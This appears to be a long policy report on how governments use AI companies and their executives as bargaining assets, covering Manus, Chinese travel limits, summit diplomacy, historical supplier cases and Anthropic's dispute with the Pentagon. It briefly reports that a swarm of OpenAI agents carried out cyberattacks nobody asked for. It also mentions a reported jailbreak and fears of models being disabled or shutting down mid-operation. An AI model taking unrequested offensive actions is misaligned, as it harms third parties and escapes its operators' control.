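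Both governments denied an exchange. Beijing said it had released the Canadians on bail for medical reasons. The White House said there was no link, although it confirmed that Biden and Xi had both raised the cases in a call two weeks earlier. China was very likely trading the two men for Meng, since the releases came within hours of each other and followed Zhao's statement. It is less clear that American prosecutors gave up anything for the men, since the prosecutors obtained an admission they could use against Huawei and avoided the risk of losing in the Canadian court. Huawei remained under indictment and export controls. The two men lost the most, although they were citizens of Canada, which had only arrested Meng at the request of the United States.

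### The founders of Manus

In 2026 the Chinese government again used its power over individuals, this time against the founders of Butterfly Effect, the start-up that made Manus. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports for users. When Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, but that summer it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Butterfly Effect for more than $2 billion and would close the start-up's remaining operations in China.

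China's commerce ministry began examining in January whether the sale of Manus to Meta broke its rules on exporting technology. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The commission prohibited the sale in a one-line statement on 27 April, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

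Meta unwound the deal, although it maintained that the purchase was lawful. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) also questioned whether China could block the purchase of a company no longer based there. From early June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meanwhile, the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that on 11 August Manus told users it was becoming independent again and would delete some of their data from its months under Meta.

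Beijing had a doubtful legal claim over a Singaporean company but firm control of its founders. Nobody has shown that the exit ban made Meta give way, and Meta had another reason to do so, since it earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. The ban may also have been routine. Fortune notes that China often stops people from leaving while it considers investigating them. Press reports of the ban date from March and April, and the separation in August does not by itself prove that Xiao and Ji can now travel.

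On the evidence so far, Beijing's intervention was a security measure with diplomatic side effects, not an attempt to gain something to trade with Washington. The exit ban gave Beijing more leverage over two people and a company than over the US government. Quartz points out that the order came weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, but no reported offer connected the founders or the sale to an American concession, and China enforced the order after the summit instead of relaxing it.

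### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

The Manus sale also made Chinese officials more anxious about losing other AI specialists. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Beijing has restricted foreign travel since early 2026 for leading experts at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials began telling founders and senior managers about wider restrictions. The spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking now need permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources expect the restrictions to cover more people.

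These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but the government has also published rules that are consistent with them. On 15 September China began to allow exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules also cover people who break technology export regulations, and analysts worry about how broad they are (Pandey, 2026, *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*).

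China has not publicly offered to let a researcher travel in return for anything, so the travel limits are a security measure that could become leverage. Their effect on safety work also has to be inferred. Chinese specialists who need permission for each trip will probably find it harder to compare test results with foreign colleagues or warn them privately about a dangerous finding. They may also hesitate to criticise an employer or a ministry when their families' passports depend on official goodwill. Bloomberg suggests the limits will also lead ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

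Washington reached researchers by a different route in June, when its export letter shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's own newest models.

### Chief executives as envoys

American presidents have long taken business leaders abroad. Since 2025, the heads of AI and chip companies have been prominent at several meetings between governments.

| Occasion | Attendance reported | Result |
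|---|---|---|
| Lunch and investment forum in Riyadh, May 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk | Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia's Humain |
| Trump's visit to Beijing, May 2026 | Huang, Tim Cook (Apple) | Discussion of AI safety standards, but no agreement |
| G7 lunch at Evian, June 2026 | Altman, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No agreement on access to American models |
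| White House dinner for Xi, September 2026 | Altman, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Lisa Su (AMD) | No result attributed to the executives |

The introduction to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) implies that Altman was in Beijing, but the article's account of the trip names only Huang and Cook. The White House guest list for the September dinner, reproduced in ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026), also includes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Huang, Su, Musk and Cook sat at Trump's table, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026).

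Executives seem to help most when both governments already want the same sale. In Riyadh, the Saudis wanted chips, Washington wanted Saudi investment, and Huang could announce an order on the spot. In Beijing, he could deliver little because the Chinese government was holding back purchases Washington had approved. The US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. By July, Stan recounts, an American trade official put the number of licensed chips shipped at "very few".

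Before the September dinner, the two governments planned small agreements on energy, farm goods and fentanyl, according to The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). After the summit, they also announced a dialogue on AI. Nothing on record suggests that either depended on who came to dinner. The executives may have been there only to show Xi how much American industry stood behind Trump, and an invitation is not evidence that anyone made a deal on a guest's behalf.

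Declining to join a presidential trip can hurt an executive's company, or at least appear to. The New York Times reported that Apple's Tim Cook turned down an invitation to join Trump's 2025 Gulf trip, and that Trump remarked on his absence while in Riyadh. Within about ten days, Trump had threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones. His stated complaint was that Apple made its phones abroad, which is enough to explain the threat, but other executives could easily have concluded that it was risky to decline an invitation.

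Amodei attended the Evian summit as a guest five days after the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline. Trump had also called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media. The National reported that Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis at the lunch, while Amodei met separately with President Macron. An executive can thus represent a company to a foreign government while the home government is punishing it, and officials in Washington may find such an executive hard to control.

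### Amodei's essay and Beijing's replies

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi's dinner at the White House, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The essay proposes three steps:

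1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

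Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China got ahead in AI. He expected the full set of measures to widen America's lead over the next three to five years. In the same essay, he wrote that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

Asked about the essay at a press conference two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*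 (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out the contradiction in Amodei seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Amodei had a commercial motive, since cheap open-source Chinese models compete with Anthropic's.

The contradiction does not rule out cooperation. Rivals can limit a danger they share while competing in other areas, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Amodei might also argue that a secure lead would let America slow down. But Beijing has little reason to accept limits that would preserve its disadvantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China the computing power to build frontier models.

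Amodei does not speak for the US government, and Trump played down calls to slow AI the day after the essay appeared. But Beijing had already made American companies' conduct an issue between the two governments. In late August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster criticised Anthropic. It said that before any "substantive" talks on AI, Washington would have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials often use the account to signal policy, though a post there is less binding than a formal demand.

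The essay therefore gave Beijing something new to cite in an existing complaint. The summit went ahead, and there is no public evidence that the essay lost Washington a concession or changed its position on chips. It could still have made the talks more awkward, because American negotiators seeking Chinese cooperation on safety had to explain why a leading advocate of that cooperation wanted China to fall further behind.

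### Are useful executives quieter about risk?

An executive who depends on a president for licences, contracts and introductions has reasons to avoid alarming the public. Altman's record partly fits this suspicion. In May 2023 he urged senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. In May 2025, five days before the events in Riyadh, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The trip may not have influenced his testimony, though. Between the two hearings, a new administration had scrapped its predecessor's AI order, Chinese developers had become stronger competitors, and OpenAI had added products that a licensing regime could delay.

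The G7 lunch is evidence to the contrary. With Trump present, Altman told the leaders that society should shape the technology's future, "not just … the companies building the most capable systems". He called for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Amodei and Hassabis also warned that companies could not govern AI alone, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) listed Altman among supporters of a voluntary slowdown. He still dined at the White House less than two weeks later.

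Closeness to government may have more effect on which risks executives emphasise. In a closed session at Evian, Amodei and Hassabis reportedly called for an American-led coalition to shape global AI rules, and Amodei wanted trade in chips and components to exclude China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first. Executives were making similar appeals before these summits. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology executives promoted the idea of a race because it served them.

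A home government can use warnings about China to justify its own controls, but it has less use for a warning that its favourite company is releasing models too fast. If officials reward only the warnings about China, executives could talk about danger constantly and still neglect the risks their own deployments create.

Some critics doubt that the warnings show any independence. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that companies gain by making AI look powerful and dangerous, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure", which raises their value to investors. By this reasoning, a frightening speech to the G7 promotes the company as a bargaining asset.

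Liu's argument explains general warnings better than warnings that harm the speaker's own interests. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, and he promised outsiders a close look at the company's work. His attack in January on chip sales to China, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), was also politically risky, but it did Anthropic little commercial harm because the company does not sell chips and some of its competitors need them.

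Speaking out may carry a penalty even when officials don't intend one. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that Amodei published another essay, this one on AI policy, on 11 June, and that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models the next day. The jailbreak that Amazon had just reported explains the timing much better, but other executives cannot be sure of that and may become more careful about what they say.

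Nobody has publicly shown that a company released a model early, weakened a safeguard or dropped a test because its chief executive had joined a delegation. Nor do the Manus reports describe a safety decision that changed because officials detained the founders. Any such effect is inferred from incentives, and some of those incentives conflict. In the simple model of refusal, an executive close to the president has more favours to lose, which raises *s*, the loss from being punished. But the same executive may be able to call an official to explain why a model is not ready, which lowers *q*, the chance of being punished.

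Internal records of a release decision from before and after a summit invitation, or accounts from employees who took part in the decision, could help show whether the invitation influenced it. Comparing executives who attend summits with those who don't would provide weaker evidence, because governments choose their guests and may already prefer agreeable ones.

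## Can a company refuse a deployment that its government wants?

No frontier AI developer has publicly turned away a foreign government that its home government wanted it to serve. Companies in other industries have faced that choice or a similar one. Anthropic has refused a demand from its own country's military, and American courts disagree about whether the government could punish the company for refusing.

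### NSO Group and Saudi Arabia

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Israel's defence ministry must license every sale abroad. *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon*, a 2022 New York Times investigation by Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti, reported that Israeli governments used these licences to gain diplomatic support. Mexico and Panama, for instance, moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after they obtained Pegasus. This suggests a link but does not prove that anyone made the licences conditional on votes.

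Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017. In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and critics accused the kingdom of using Pegasus against people close to him. NSO denied any link to the killing but cancelled the Saudi contract. According to the same reporters, Israeli officials encouraged the company to resume work for the Saudis, and it did in 2019 under new owners. NSO had refused a customer its home government wanted it to serve, but the refusal lasted only months. Officials seem to have needed no threat, since the contract was worth $55 million and Israel was allowing other surveillance firms to work for the Saudis anyway.

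In 2020 the ministry let the Saudi licence lapse over concerns about abuse, and the system began to fail without maintenance. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Israel was then establishing relations with Gulf states, and its airliners needed Saudi airspace to reach them directly. Netanyahu's office told the ministry to solve the problem at once. That night NSO's compliance officer declined to switch the system back on without a signed licence, but gave way when the ministry agreed to send an email.

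Netanyahu denied offering spyware in return for political favours. If the reporters' account is right, the crown prince used the airspace as leverage over Israel and got the licence in return. The compliance officer could check only that the ministry had approved the supply, not how the Saudis would use Pegasus.

### Aramco and the American military

In 1973 the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, produced nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil. Exxon, Texaco, Standard Oil of California and Mobil owned three quarters of it, and the Saudi state owned the rest. That October, after the United States sent weapons to Israel during the Yom Kippur War, King Faisal cut production and banned oil shipments to America.

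The Saudi government made Aramco enforce the ban, and the company had to account for where its cargoes went. The ban applied to supplies for the US armed forces anywhere in the world, including some fuel that foreign refineries made from Saudi crude. Aramco's American owners obeyed, as a Senate subcommittee under Frank Church later documented. They feared losing their concession if they refused. In November Washington invoked the Defense Production Act to direct oil companies to supply the forces from other sources.

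Saudi Arabia thus decided where Saudi oil went, while the Pentagon found other fuel. Aramco's owners did not object to supplying the American military, but they held back because the Saudi government controlled the wells and told them to. Obeying did not protect their ownership for long, as the Saudi state took 60% of Aramco in 1974 and had bought the rest by 1980.

### Dresser France and the Soviet pipeline

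Dresser France, the French subsidiary of the Dallas engineering company Dresser Industries, had contracted to build 21 compressors for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports for the pipeline, and in June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Dresser Industries told Dresser France to comply.

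In August the French government requisitioned the work, so managers who refused to deliver would break French law. Dresser France loaded three compressors onto a Soviet ship at Le Havre. The US Commerce Department immediately cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. Other European governments also backed their own firms' pipeline contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

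France prevailed on the shipment, and Dresser was punished for about eleven weeks. The company could hardly have avoided some penalty, because each government had made it illegal to obey the other.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX began sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on them. That September, Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet with explosive drone boats. Musk declined, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson then corrected this. Musk has also said that American sanctions on Crimea barred the service there.

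In this case SpaceX turned down a foreign customer, the government of a US ally. There is no public evidence that Washington ordered SpaceX to provide the coverage, so the case doesn't show what happens when a company's home government insists. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. Isaacson reports that SpaceX's new arrangements with the military let officials decide how to use the equipment they paid for, so Musk no longer had to make some of these decisions.

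In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk called the report false, and wrote the next month that SpaceX would never "use it as a bargaining chip". Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. If Reuters' sources were right, the Americans tried to trade a private company's service for a foreign concession, but Musk's denial and the lack of a document leave that unproved. Carrying out such a threat would have meant asking SpaceX to abandon a customer, the reverse of the decision it faced in 2022.

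### What decided the older cases

| Case | Who controlled the switch | Opposite orders? | Substitute | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group, 2018–2020 | The company and the Israeli defence ministry | No | Other surveillance firms | The Israeli government |
| Aramco, 1973 | Saudi Arabia | In effect | Oil from other countries | Saudi Arabia, though the Pentagon found other fuel |
| Dresser France, 1982 | France, where the compressors stood | Yes | Some, from other European firms | France |
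| Starlink, 2022 | SpaceX | No | Nothing on that scale | SpaceX |

Whether a company can refuse depends largely on who physically controls the product. Saudi Arabia had the wells and France had the compressors, so Washington could punish the companies but could not control where the goods went. SpaceX ran its own satellites, so its headquarters could decide to refuse. A frontier model that a company runs on its own servers resembles Starlink. The same model on a customer's closed network, or in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, is more like the compressors on the dock at Le Havre, because someone else has physical control of it.

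Conflicting orders from two governments left Dresser and Aramco with no safe choice, but also gave their managers an excuse, because they could tell one government that the other had left them no option. NSO had no such excuse because it had only one home government, which wanted the Saudis back as customers.

A government can more easily tolerate a refusal when it has a substitute. The Pentagon could buy other oil, so it had less reason to punish Aramco's owners. But the refusal then does less to prevent harm. After NSO withdrew, Saudi dissidents still had to worry about the other spyware firms.

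### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Their version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the public one and could be used to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it kept the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model.

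For about two years nobody at the Pentagon treated the two limits as a security problem. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include similar language, "any lawful use".

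Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, the company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

*Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026) raises a puzzle about this argument. Mass surveillance is already unlawful, and using autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law, so a clause limited to lawful purposes arguably excludes both. One answer is that the government's lawyers would decide what was lawful, often in secret. A written limit would give the company a say in that decision, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

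#### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was too dangerous to use but also essential to the government.

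Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

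Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written the day before. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that it wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had grown hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

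On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

The Pentagon soon had substitutes for Claude. Lawfare reports that Elon Musk's xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions, and that OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after the designation. OpenAI said its red lines were much like Anthropic's. But the contract language it published limits autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Hegseth can rewrite department policy. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses but could not stop the Pentagon from seeking another company's model for them.

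The refusal was expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over these losses, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen. The court replied that its early order had held off most of the damage.

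#### Two courts

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not the kind of saboteur described in the statute before her, partly because it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

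The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 8 April the court declined to suspend that designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of procurement during a war. The judges did accept that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

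On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 act as covering the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote off switch, but Katsas reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the military cannot use old versions forever.

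The wording of the statutes allows both rulings to stand, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings conflict on why the government acted. Katsas held that the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its speech. He pointed out, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon nevertheless hired it and kept negotiating until the talks failed.

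Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The limits had also been in place for two years without trouble, and the private negotiations stayed courteous, so she thought the new element was publicity. She added that the government's lawyers said they feared secret changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk they described.

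Both judges have evidence for their readings, and officials may have had both motives. The D.C. Circuit's reading is more worrying for other companies, because it means a company can receive the label just for openly declining a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this point in dissent, writing that Anthropic's replacement would face the choice to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She interpreted the act as covering deception and subversion, not a supplier that states its restrictions openly.

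Neither ruling settles whether the government could force Anthropic to build models for the disputed uses. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that the company would have had to create new Claude models willing to carry out those uses. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a web designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs. Özden would apply the same protection to a developer. If courts agreed, a company could resist an order to retrain its model, though it could still lose its contracts. But a judge might reject the analogy and treat a model's willingness to select targets as a function of a product rather than as the company's expression.

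#### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November. The government's appeal against Lin's early order is on hold while the Washington case continues.

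Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon has not obtained an unrestricted Claude.

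### What a domestic dispute can show about bargaining abroad

The dispute was domestic. No foreign government asked for Claude, and Washington was not seeking a concession from anyone. The company was therefore not refusing to serve as a bargaining asset, and a case in which it did would differ in some ways.

The Pentagon wanted a capable model and could get one from another company. A foreign ministry that had negotiated for access to Mythos might not accept a substitute. The company's refusal would then be more effective, but also more irritating to the officials who had promised the model.

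The legal tools would differ as well. The supply-chain statutes concern what the American government buys for its own systems, so a refusal to serve, say, the Saudi interior ministry would not obviously fall under either. The Defense Production Act reaches further because it defines national defence to include "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation". A president could argue that this allows an order to supply an ally first. It is unclear whether the Act would also allow an order to remove a safeguard, and the Pentagon dropped its threat before a court could consider the question. A government can also punish a refusal with formally unrelated tools, and the June export directive showed how quickly a government can take a model off the market.

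The dispute is better evidence of how severe a punishment can be and how quickly it can come. It gives executives a real case for estimating two variables in the simple model of refusal: *q*, the chance of being punished, and *s*, the severity of the punishment. Hegseth acted within three days of his ultimatum. Anthropic waited seventeen days after suing for its first court protection, and more than six months for a ruling from the D.C. Circuit, which went against it. A company that refused just before a summit would have to live with the consequences for at least as long.

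A company can refuse if it has enough other business. Anthropic could give up a contract worth up to $200 million because it sold mostly to companies, and Lin's injunction kept those companies from having to choose between Anthropic and the government. NSO, by contrast, went back to a large customer within months. A smaller developer that depended on the state for revenue would probably have signed.

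### Should a company hold a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The democratic version of this objection is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Fried develops it with three observations. First, terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are imprecise, and in a democracy legislatures, courts and military authorities normally interpret them. Second, if every supplier sets its own rules, an operation could comply with one company's policy and violate another's. Third, once the military depends on AI, a company that can suspend access has political power, whether or not it wants it.

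Starlink's role in Ukraine supports the objection. In 2022 one executive decided how far a Ukrainian attack could reach, without a hearing, a published rule or an appeal. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah conceded part of the point at the Vatican in May 2026, when he said that developers alone cannot set the ethical boundaries of their systems, because commercial incentives shape what they build.

But the other precedents make the democratic argument harder to apply. Israel had an elected government when it helped to restore Saudi access to Pegasus, but Israeli voters could not judge the decision because officials kept it secret. France and the United States were both democracies when they gave Dresser France opposite orders, so the company could not resolve the conflict by obeying "the elected government."

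The argument from reliability is that a company's limits could disrupt operations in the middle of a battle. Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The best evidence on this side is Michael's declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Aramco shows that the fear of losing a supplier in wartime is realistic, although its owners cut off the American military because another government told them to. Starlink's refusal was the company's own decision, made in the middle of a war, and Ukraine had no replacement for the service.

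Anthropic's limits posed less of this danger than Starlink's coverage did. The company had written them into its terms in advance, so planners could take them into account. A Claude model on a classified network does not change after installation, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Katsas was right that the military would eventually need newer versions from a company it distrusted, but that is a reason to find another supplier over the following year, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. Military opinion was also not unanimous, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

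The case for the company starts from the idea that a supplier answers for harm it can foresee. Fried describes Anthropic's position as being that developers cannot disclaim responsibility for how customers use their systems. NSO is strong evidence that courts and governments may hold developers responsible. Israel had licensed NSO's exports, but the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2021 over its customers' spying. American courts rejected its claim to share the immunity of the governments it served. In 2025 a jury ordered it to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking the service's users, an award the judge later cut to about $4 million. Israel's approval did not protect NSO from any of this, so it would be unfair to make a company liable for a sale it had no say in.

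The case for letting a company refuse is weak when the refusal depends on predicting what a foreign government will do. Musk said he feared that an attack on Sevastopol would lead to a dangerous escalation. Ukraine attacked the port with drone boats the next month anyway, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A satellite company knows how its own equipment performs but has no special ability to predict what Moscow will do. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rested mostly on knowledge of its own product, since its engineers had tested how often Claude fails. Its limit on surveillance depended more on a judgement about the state of American law, where the company has expertise but no special authority. The weapons limit is therefore easier to defend as a supplier's decision, even for someone who thinks Congress should decide the surveillance limit.

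The Aramco case is a warning to both sides that a company's refusal can serve a foreign government's coercion as easily as a principle. If an AI developer depended on one foreign state for most of its revenue or data centres, officials at home would have good reason to ask whose interests its refusal served.

Whether a company can veto a government's plans depends largely on whether the government has another supplier. Anthropic could withhold its labour and its product from the Pentagon, but it could not stop the Pentagon from doing anything because xAI and OpenAI were ready to sign, so calling its refusal a veto over the military is an exaggeration. Starlink came much closer to having a veto because Ukraine had no alternative. The democratic objection to a company veto is therefore strongest against a company that nobody can replace, which is also the kind a government would most like to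 bargain with.

In a bargain between governments, the objection must also account for the people the product is used against. When the Pentagon uses Claude to watch Americans, they can at least vote against the officials responsible. A Saudi dissident whose phone carried Pegasus had no vote in Israel and no real vote at home. If the company's government has traded access to the product for something it wants, it has a reason not to look closely at how the buyer uses it. The company may then be the only party to the deal that both knows how the product is used and has a motive to object.

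## What happens to what a company tells the public and outside testers?

Outsiders can object to a bargain between governments only if they find out about it. In one well-documented case from the arms trade, the foreign government wanted silence.

### BAE Systems and the Saudi threat

The British arms manufacturer BAE Systems and its predecessor had sold military aircraft to Saudi Arabia since 1985 under a series of contracts called Al-Yamamah, for which the Saudis paid in crude oil. In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began to investigate whether BAE had paid bribes in connection with them. The public knew little about the contracts. Britain's National Audit Office had examined them, but its 1992 report remained unpublished, and in 2006 the head of the office refused to give investigators a copy.

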